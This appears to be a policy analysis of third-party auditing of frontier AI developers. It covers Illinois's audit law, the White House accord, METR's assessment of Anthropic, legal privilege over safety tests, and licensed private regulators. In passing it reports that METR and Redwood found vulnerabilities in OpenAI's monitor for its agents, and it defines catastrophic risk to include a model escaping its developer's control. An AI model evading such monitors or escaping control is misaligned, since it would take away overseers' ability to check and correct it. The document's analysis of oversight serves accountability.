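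By this test, the EU AI Office should do more of its own evaluation. Developers release new models every few months, so the office will need testers for as long as it supervises the industry. Outside contractors could help it start faster, particularly if they hand over their code and train its staff. If they deliver only a procedure and a score, the office will need them again for the next model.

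Independence is a separate reason to use outside reviewers. The Australian department had built the welfare system and had overlooked some of its faults for years, so even excellent staff might have been poor judges of their own work. But an outside reviewer needn't be private, as the Ombudsman's investigation showed.

A government department that hires a consultancy needs some of the expertise it is buying in order to write a sensible brief, choose between bidders and judge the result. Without that expertise, it tends to rely on the firm's reputation and on whether the report looks professional. It may then fail to notice a bad report, and so not learn which firms to avoid. Employing a few specialists who could do part of the work themselves would be enough to prevent this, and would cost much less than doing everything in-house.

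Some governments are now asking consultants how they should use AI. Newfoundland and Labrador began requiring bidders to declare whether they would use AI after false citations were found in two reports written for the province, one of them by Deloitte Canada, according to paNOW's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). paNOW also reported that Canada's federal employment department still planned to have Deloitte design a standard process for officials to reuse whenever they build or introduce AI tools. The department said this work differed from Deloitte's contracts with other governments. If it adopts the process, it will judge its later AI projects, including any it buys from Deloitte, by a method Deloitte designed.

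## Outside audits of frontier AI developers in Illinois and the White House accord

The EU AI Office's contractors can write tests for dangerous models, but outsiders also need access to the companies that build them. Until recently, American developers could decide whether to grant that access, and their safety frameworks contained few firm promises to do so.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could have promised much more by adopting commitments that others had already made.

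Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many promises were also too vague for an outsider to check. Companies used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for decisions about pausing development. No company scored 25% or more on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

The study scored what companies had written, and some companies do more than they promise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a voluntary pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Any of them can decline to join the next pilot.

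California and New York already had laws requiring large developers to disclose their safety practices. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that neither law requires an independent audit. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what counts as a violation. The state would also have trouble detecting violations.

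### What Illinois requires

Illinois added the missing audit requirement with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026. The bill had passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Act takes effect in January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the audits don't start until 2028.

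The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model needs an audit if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The Act covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover, for example, a chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly bad medical advice.

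Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. It must follow the framework and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with these duties.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares would surely count, but a large consulting contract might not. Sarbanes–Oxley lists services that an auditor can't sell to its audit client, but Illinois has no similar list. The Act also doesn't require auditors to rotate or hold a licence, though some bills in Congress would license them.

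The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. This is a stronger right than New York City gave its bias auditors. But the Act doesn't expressly mention staff interviews or access to the models. The developer can also make the auditor read documents on site and restrict note-taking. That may be reasonable for documents that would help someone steal a model, but an auditor who can't keep notes will find it hard to defend its conclusions.

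The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have enough power. The report must disclose the methods used and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general are also entitled only to a redacted copy. The attorney general could probably obtain the full report during a lawsuit, but might need it beforehand to know whether a lawsuit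 was worth bringing.

This is a strange choice, because the Act makes developers pay the agency's costs of running the scheme. Illinois could therefore hire specialists at the industry's expense, but they might have to review a document with its most important pages redacted.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework risks a fine of as much as $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue, and the Act sets no penalty for an auditor who passes a developer that should have failed.

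### Auditing a company against its own promises

The Act lets each developer write most of the criteria for its own audit. Suppose one developer promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release, and another promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate". Both release a model without outside testing. The first has broken its framework and could be fined, while the second only needs to show that it considered outside testing, perhaps with the minutes of a meeting.

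The first developer's lawyers might reasonably advise it to weaken its promise. The Act allows this if the developer publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had already weakened commitments without clearly explaining why, so having to publish a reason is an improvement. But the Act gives auditors no power to reject a bad reason.

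The audit is still worth having. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer ran the tests it promised or whether the executive in charge of safety can stop a release. An Illinois auditor should be able to find out both, and the required assessment of internal controls lets a conscientious auditor criticise arrangements that technically comply. But it is mostly a compliance audit, so a developer with weak safeguards could pass.

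### Four layers in the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, is voluntary. It has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee.

These layers closely resemble the "three lines" model that internal auditors use in large companies. The people who run the business are the first line and manage its risks day to day. Risk and compliance specialists are the second line and challenge them. Internal auditors are the third line and report to the board so that managers can't silence them. Outside auditors are not part of any of the three lines.

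The accord's internal team could belong to either the second line or the third. If the team discovers that engineers have been switching off a monitoring system to save time, the finding may go no further than the executive who wants the next model released quickly, if that is who the team reports to. The directors will at least hear about it if the team reports to the board committee. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied didn't mention internal audit, so many developers would probably have to create an internal audit function.

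The outside layer is even less clear. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as one to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". Under that wording, a developer could claim to have kept its word by hiring either an auditor to check its procedures or an evaluator to test its models. Firms that sell assurance, such as EY and Schellman, would benefit if the pledge were read as emphasising controls, while an organisation like METR would be the obvious choice if it were read as emphasising model testing.

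A promise to "partner" with an outside evaluator also doesn't settle who chooses the evaluator, what it can see or whether it can publish its findings. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could choose an evaluator that asked for little access.

The accord is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit because it is a voluntary pledge. The Act lets developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if the state has designated it and it requires audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. If a federal agency later turned the accord into detailed requirements, Illinois could accept them.

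### A proposal for deeper audits

The most detailed plan for how outside audits could develop predates both the Act and the accord. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. They argue that publishing more information isn't enough, because many of the details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret.

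| | Illinois Act | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Catastrophes | Misuse, unintended behaviour by AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI |
| Criteria | The Act and the developer's own framework | The developer's claims and policies, regulations and the industry's best practices |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Can include model internals, training processes, records of how computing power is used, and staff interviews |
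| Timing | Once a year | Periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring |
| Who gets the full report | The developer | The board, executives and, in some cases, regulators |
| Who checks the auditor | Nobody in particular | An accreditation programme and a nonprofit overseer modelled on the PCAOB |

The proposal would also grade audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can vouch mainly for a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this as the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI.

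At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and examines risks across the whole company, including those from models that only employees use. The paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

A level 1 auditor might well fail to catch a developer that hid what it really sold, as the implant maker PIP did. If the report stated the audit's level, readers would at least know that the auditor had taken the developer's word for it.

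Higher levels need more time as well as more access. An auditor can test one model through its ordinary interface in a couple of weeks, but understanding how a company makes decisions and checking whether staff follow them takes far longer. The results also go out of date, so a yearly Illinois audit could describe a model the developer had replaced months earlier. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire when one stops being true.

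Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that could do these audits or profit from them, including METR, UL Solutions and AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate. The paper acknowledges the danger of developers paying their own auditors and calls for other payment models to be explored urgently. It also calls for standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

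### Accountants and technical evaluators

Illinois wants its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and to have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier AI safety. An accounting firm could meet the second requirement by bringing in subcontractors. A technical nonprofit would find the first requirement harder to meet, because it would have to learn practices that accountants have developed over a century.

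Accountants are good at tracing a claim back to a record, such as the signature on a release, and at noticing when the record is missing. They are also used to signing their names to a conclusion and defending it in court. These skills help little in judging whether a model could do dangerous research without its developer noticing.

METR (2026) took a different approach when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, before release. Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks how well its models do AI research. METR also had ten business days to test the model and could see its reasoning. In one task, the model had to do open-ended research and write it up. Evaluators need to know whether a high score reflects real ability or the model has only learned the test.

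Evaluators can also judge whether a safeguard works. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks probing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An auditor with a checklist might have confirmed only that OpenAI had a monitoring system.

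METR's terms for the Mythos 5.1 assessment would worry an accountant because Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR did the work unpaid, which removes one conflict of interest.

The obvious solution is to combine the two professions. Brundage and colleagues suggest doing this through subcontracting or consortia, and Anthropic is already working with Accenture as well as METR and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture brings scale, but it makes money from helping businesses adopt AI, so its independence deserves at least as much attention as METR's.

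### METR inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the best example so far of what an outside evaluator can do with deep access. METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps build better AI, a developer's models could improve faster than its safeguards or outsiders' ability to check them.

The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half METR employees, or about six months of one person's time. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic didn't pay METR but provided its models free for the analysis.

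In October, Anthropic also gave six METR employees company equipment and a workspace, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported. For the research on acceleration, however, METR relied on records and interviews. It did not ask for or receive access to try Anthropic's unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

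Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. One piece of evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. It had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

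METR estimated that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement very uncertain. An accountant could confirm that the benchmark scores matched Anthropic's records, but estimating how much of the change came from AI rather than other causes, such as better hiring, takes a specialist.

The number mattered because Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

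METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. No outsider could have made this criticism by reading the public report. METR was also questioning how Anthropic applied its own criteria, a kind of question that EY largely avoided in its audit of Facebook.

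A few days later, in an amended securities filing of November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, so it's hard to say how much METR's criticism contributed.

### The redacted evidence

Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms were improving and details of its forecasts and bottlenecks.

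Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that outsiders would find METR's work harder to verify. But he said the information had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research.

This is a better argument for secrecy than most companies have. If AI is advancing too quickly, publishing instructions for speeding it up could make the problem worse. But this only justifies keeping the evidence from competitors and the public. A government specialist could read it in a secure room without helping any other developer. Under the Illinois Act, Anthropic could probably redact similar material from an audit report as trade secrets, and the state would start with the same gaps as everyone else.

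METR did have some protection. It alone controlled its methods and conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than a summary that leaves out the awkward parts without saying so, and Illinois's rule that developers must describe and justify their redactions should help in the same way.

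Anthropic also limited the work before METR had written anything. It could refuse individual requests, and partway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion, so there's no reason to assume it had found anything embarrassing. But outsiders should verify developers' claims about their spending on safety, and Brundage and colleagues say auditors should have access to information about how computing power is allocated.

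Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Paid auditors have the same incentive, but with fees at stake instead of access. One member of the team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Because so few people can do these assessments, developers will often want to hire their assessors.

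### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On October 9, 2026, while METR was still working at Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

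The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

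Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. OpenAI had let METR attack its monitoring system that summer, but a company can work with an evaluator and still have legitimate rules about what its staff may send it. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make employees at any developer more cautious. A researcher who isn't sure whether the agreement with an evaluator covers a document now has a strong reason to withhold it, and the evaluator may never learn that it exists.

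The Illinois Act wouldn't clearly solve this problem. Its whistleblower section protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the outside auditor. Legislators could add the auditor and give it the right to interview employees without their managers present.

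## How law firms interpret audit duties and what legal privilege hides

The first Illinois audits are more than a year away and no court has interpreted the Act, so developers have to ask lawyers what the audit duty means. Large American law firms published notes on the Act around the time the governor signed it. These notes are the best public evidence of how private advisers interpret an audit law before any official does.

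### What the firms tell their clients

The firms disagree about what the auditor has to check. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), Wilson Sonsini (2026) and Morrison Foerster limit the audit to the part of the Act on safety frameworks. Cooley, Latham & Watkins and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. Crowell & Moring expects auditors to examine "model risks and mitigations" in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). A developer that follows DLA Piper might not ask its auditor to check whether it reported dangerous incidents on time. One that follows Cooley would, and one that follows Crowell & Moring might also expect questions about how dangerous its models are.

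None of the firms explains what "generally accepted auditing standards" means in the Act. In American accounting, the phrase refers to rules that the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, writes for audits of financial statements. The general principles, such as gathering enough evidence, would apply to AI audits too, but the rules don't cover how to judge a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

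| Question | Where the notes agree | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| What makes an auditor independent? | Those that explain the term mostly restate the Act's ban on financial interests | Latham & Watkins warns that AI safety researchers may lack "institutional independence" |
| What are "generally accepted" auditing standards? | No firm defines them | Cooley, Levi and colleagues and Crowell & Moring repeat the phrase, and the others leave it out |
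| What should developers do before 2028? | Most advise an early start | Latham & Watkins: engage an auditor and document internal controls. Levi and colleagues: consider a trial audit. Wilson Sonsini: no steps listed |
| Which existing frameworks can they use? | Several suggest building on compliance work for the California and New York laws | Latham & Watkins also suggests looking for auditors with experience of SOC 2, cybersecurity or algorithmic audits |
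| Which gaps or risks does the firm notice? | Little overlap | DLA Piper: "internal controls" has no definition, and the state has no explicit right to the unredacted report. Latham & Watkins: few qualified auditors. Cooley: reports may become "roadmaps for regulators". Wilson Sonsini: a possible federal challenge |

No firm asks whether a large consulting contract counts as a financial interest. Crowell & Moring says developers must give the state a copy of the audit report "upon request", while most of the other firms say developers must send a redacted copy without waiting for a request.

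These notes are marketing, and Skadden labels its note as advertising. Cooley's carries a notice that AI may have helped to generate the content. A firm may give a paying client quite different advice in private. Much of the notes' shared wording comes from the statute, so the similarity doesn't show that the firms copied each other.

DLA Piper, Crowell & Moring and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) all describe the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard or close to one, although this idea isn't in the statute. A client that accepts this description will probably build one compliance programme for the whole country, as Crowell & Moring recommends.

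### How advice becomes law

If most developers adopt Latham & Watkins' suggestions for "internal controls", which include a chief AI safety officer, board oversight and written procedures for escalating incidents, auditors will soon expect every developer to have them. Suppose that a few years later, the attorney general has to decide whether to sue a developer that has none of these controls but lets its testers block any release. That arrangement might be safer, but it would look deficient compared with other developers' controls, and a judge with no other standard to compare it with might agree.

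Something like this happened with complaint procedures in American workplaces. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) describes how personnel professionals promoted these procedures as protection against discrimination suits before courts had given them much weight. The advice became more accurate in 1998, partly because so many employers had followed it. That year the Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use such a procedure.

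Advisers can also exaggerate a legal threat. In a 1992 study, Edelman, Steven Abraham and Erlanger found that personnel and law journals greatly overstated the danger of lawsuits for wrongful dismissal. Personnel managers and lawyers both stood to gain, since frightened employers need more of their help.

Edelman's later study of federal opinions found that judges were most likely to defer to an employer's procedures when the person suing had little clout, or when the case depended on something a judge couldn't observe directly. The safety of an AI model is very hard for a judge to observe, so judges may be especially likely to defer in AI cases.

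For *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the legal scholar Ari Waldman interviewed people who work on privacy in and around technology companies. He found that companies often turned broad privacy duties into checklists and paperwork, with help from vendors that sold compliance software. His evidence is stronger on what companies do than on whether judges accept it.

Regulators don't always accept a favourable assessment. Under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Facebook had to have an outside assessor review its privacy programme every two years. PwC found the programme effective over a period in which Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. The assessment may have delayed action against Facebook, but after the press exposed the problem, the commission imposed a $5 billion penalty in 2019.

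For frontier AI, the notes show that advisers are giving similar advice, and some evidence suggests that companies are aligning their procedures. Crowell & Moring reports that OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to match the three states' requirements and released it on the day the Illinois House passed the bill. But OpenAI could have done this by reading the laws itself. No regulator or judge has yet treated the common procedures as enough. The few large developers can all afford their own lawyers, so they may depend less on outside advice than thousands of ordinary employers did.

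### What happened to reports on cyberattacks

Law firms can also influence what an auditor sees. During discovery in an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Attorney–client privilege exempts confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and it can extend to an outside expert who helps the lawyer give that advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared because of an expected lawsuit, though an opponent can sometimes obtain it by showing a substantial need. A company can lose attorney–client privilege by showing the material to any outsider, but it may keep work-product protection unless the outsider is an adversary.

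Neither rule protects the underlying facts. If an engineer knows that a model leaks personal data, the other side can question the engineer under oath. But without the report, the other side may not know what to ask.

The best evidence of how these rules affect investigations comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. After a breach, a company often calls the hotline on its insurance policy, which may connect it directly to a law firm. The lawyers then usually help choose the investigators, sign a contract with them and define what they will examine. One investigator called the lawyer "the most important client". Four law firms have most of the relationships with cyber insurers, so an investigator who annoys one of these firms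 could lose a lot of work.

All 23 lawyers in the study said they didn't always encourage a written final report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. When investigators did write one, lawyers often edited it, and one asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several lawyers didn't want written recommendations, because a client that ignored one and suffered another attack would look negligent. Lawyers were more willing to allow a report if the client's security had been good, so there tended to be less written about the worst failures.

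A ruling in favour of disclosure made this worse. After hackers stole data on 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, the bank's law firm had the security company Mandiant investigate under its direction. A court nevertheless ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report, because the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway. One lawyer said that investigators wrote reports in about 75% of cases before the ruling and in at most 25% afterwards.

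Without a report, a company's technical staff had less evidence to support requests for money to fix the problem. Investigators complained that lawyers garbled recommendations when passing them on. Insurers almost never received written findings, though they could have used them to work out which defences prevent attacks. After heavy losses from ransomware in 2020, one underwriter rebuilt their company's risk model from personal understanding and "not from real data".

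Lawyers withheld reports from insurers, saying that sharing them could destroy privilege. No court had directly decided this, and there is a good argument that insurers and policyholders share a common legal interest, which would preserve the privilege. Insurers mostly followed the lawyers' interpretation anyway, partly because they might have lost customers by demanding reports.

Regulators got more cooperation when they had power over the company. One lawyer always complied with requests from the SEC, because clients had to deal with it on other matters. Many thought requests from the Federal Trade Commission weren't worth complying with. A state insurance regulator that could revoke licences usually got what it asked for.

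Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common these practices are. They relied on notes instead of recordings, didn't interview companies' in-house lawyers and didn't measure whether missing reports led to more attacks. They did send participants a summary of the findings to check. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, added data on business relationships and a workshop to validate the results.

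### Privilege over AI tests

An AI company can use the same arrangement for its tests. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's hiring software discriminates by race, age and disability. On May 29, 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California denied their request for data from Workday's bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also noted that Workday hadn't submitted the data to a regulator.

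Workday had stated in a published "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests its software for bias, but the judge held that mentioning the tests didn't waive privilege. Applicants therefore can't see the results, though they did win access to some of Workday's own workforce records.

The ruling went further than some earlier decisions on cybersecurity. When the health insurer Premera tried to withhold technology audits done before it was hacked, a court refused because regular audits were part of the company's normal business, even though lawyers had supervised them. Workday also appears to test its products regularly, according to Favro's *AI Governance*, but it persuaded the judge that its lawyers had done more than supervise. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, but Maatman and colleagues at the law firm Duane Morris drew on it to advise companies in general to put their bias testing under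 lawyers' direction.

In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, the lawyers Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke suggest separating red-teaming done for legal advice from red-teaming done for business purposes, and using different teams for each. They say the safest course is to show regulators and the public nothing based on the legal tests, or as little as possible.

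Suppose a developer's law firm hires biologists to attack a model's safeguards, and the biologists report serious failures by phone. The developer's engineers run separate, easier tests, which the model passes. When the Illinois auditor asks for everything "reasonably necessary", the developer might hand over the engineers' results and claim privilege over the rest. The auditor could then approve the developer's testing without learning of the failures.

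Courts disagree about whether giving documents to an auditor waives privilege, so the developer's lawyers would have a defensible reason to withhold them. In the cybersecurity study, lawyers were more likely to refuse reports to auditors than to the other outsiders who asked for them. Among the firms' notes on the Illinois Act, only Cooley's mentions privilege, and it just advises clients to review the role of privilege in audits.

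Frontier developers are limited in what they can hide behind legal privilege, because companies can't make ordinary engineering discussions privileged just by inviting a lawyer. In a copyright case, OpenAI tried to withhold staff messages about model safety and training. In October 2025 the court ordered it to produce most of the disputed material, according to Favro's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*. OpenAI had set up a Slack channel on its general counsel's instructions, but the court still judged each message separately.

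### The case for confidentiality

The main argument for privilege is that people look harder for faults when the results can't be used against them. A developer might choose not to test for a danger if every bad result could end up in court. Lawyers who know about a problem can also press the client to fix it, and directors may take a lawyer's warning that they are breaking the law more seriously than an engineer's request for more time. Under rules that followed Sarbanes–Oxley, lawyers who represent listed companies before the SEC must report evidence of serious securities violations to senior management, and to the board if management doesn't respond properly.

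The cybersecurity study partly tests the argument about candour. Security checks before a break-in are seldom privileged, but most interviewees thought companies did them anyway, because preventing an attack mattered more than avoiding an embarrassing document. A few lawyers worried that some clients held back, and others admitted toning down the reports. After a break-in, fear of disclosure had a much larger effect.

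If AI companies behave similarly, confidentiality is easier to justify for reviews of serious incidents than for routine tests. Developers need routine tests to build products that work, and customers increasingly ask for them. The Workday ruling therefore protects work that probably needs it least. But tests for rare catastrophes bring little commercial benefit, so fear of lawsuits might discourage them more than it discourages ordinary security checks.

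### Separating legal advice from facts owed to a regulator

Abolishing privilege for AI investigations could backfire, as the Capital One ruling did, because companies might stop putting their findings in writing. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a special privilege for responding to cyberattacks that wouldn't depend on hiring a lawyer. A company could share its report with insurers, auditors and regulators without losing the privilege. In return, it would have to disclose a standard set of facts about the attack, which regulators and people suing the company could use. The privilege wouldn't cover security checks done before the attack.

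For an AI incident, privilege might protect a lawyer's opinion on liability and the staff's early theories about the cause. The company would have to give the regulator the model version, the relevant logs, the safeguards that failed and the date when staff first noticed the incident. Illinois requires much less. According to Morrison Foerster, the initial report of a critical incident must give the date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure also requires, where applicable, details of the vulnerabilities the attackers exploited and the defences in place.

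A company that collects its own evidence can still leave things out. The payment card industry deals with this by requiring a certified investigator to examine certain breaches and report the findings to the industry. When hackers broke into the retailer Target in 2013, one team investigated for the card companies and another helped Target's lawyers. Target accepted that the people suing it could see the first team's work, and a court let it keep the second team's work confidential. The lawyers in the study thought two investigations were too expensive for most companies, but a large frontier developer could afford them.

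Legislators could also specify in law that giving a document to the Illinois auditor or a state agency doesn't waive privilege. Two federal cybersecurity laws already do this for some reports to the government. Congress would be better placed to make such a rule for AI, because federal courts don't have to follow state privilege law when they decide federal claims.

A simpler option is to require particular tests by law and make developers report the results. Schwarcz and colleagues argue that technical work doesn't become privileged just because a law requires it and a lawyer coordinates it. If Illinois required a specific test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, a developer would find it much harder to claim that it ran the test mainly to help its lawyers.

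## Licensed private regulators under the FRONTIER Act and similar proposals

A legislature that wants to require particular tests of AI models has to choose the tests and keep revising the list as the models change. Several proposals would leave this work to government-licensed private organisations. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. Its licensed verifiers would judge whether the largest developers' safety measures are good enough, whereas the Illinois audit mostly checks whether developers keep their own promises.

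### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that AI regulation has two deficits. The technical deficit is that legislatures and agencies can't turn their goals into technical requirements quickly enough. Governments usually respond by asking standards bodies to write these requirements, as the EU did for its AI Act. This leads to the democratic deficit, because private experts who don't answer to voters end up deciding how much risk some people should bear for the benefit of others.

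Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first published their proposal for licensed private regulators in 2019. In their scheme, the government sets the outcome it wants, which might be a number, such as the share of fraudulent transactions a bank may approve, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators then apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. Every company in the industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors the company and can penalise it, while the government audits the regulators.

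Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will lead regulators to invest in better technology. A private regulator of banks, for example, might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems. Hadfield and Clark think the public sector is unlikely to build such tools. A private regulator could also work in many countries, with a licence from each.

England and Wales already have a similar system for lawyers, in which a public board oversees several regulators and some law firms can move from one to another. The government can judge that system partly by counting complaints, and it could compare two private regulators of cars by their crash rates, but AI catastrophes would be too rare to compare regulators of frontier AI this way. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every problem, and rare disasters look like one of the hardest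 cases for such markets.

The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers certified by a licensed private body would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. Developers would lose this protection if they behaved recklessly or deceitfully. The government could withdraw the private body's licence for negligence, such as ignoring violations.

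SB 813, a failed California bill from 2025, offered a similar bargain. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have given the developer a legal defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification without requiring it. But if a body certified a model carelessly, the developer could still have used the certificate in court against the model's victims.

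Other states have been more cautious. Virginia opted for a study, due in November 2026. Connecticut opted for a pilot programme for independent verification organizations (IVOs), the usual American name for these private bodies. A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how many qualified organisations would apply.

### How to pay a private regulator

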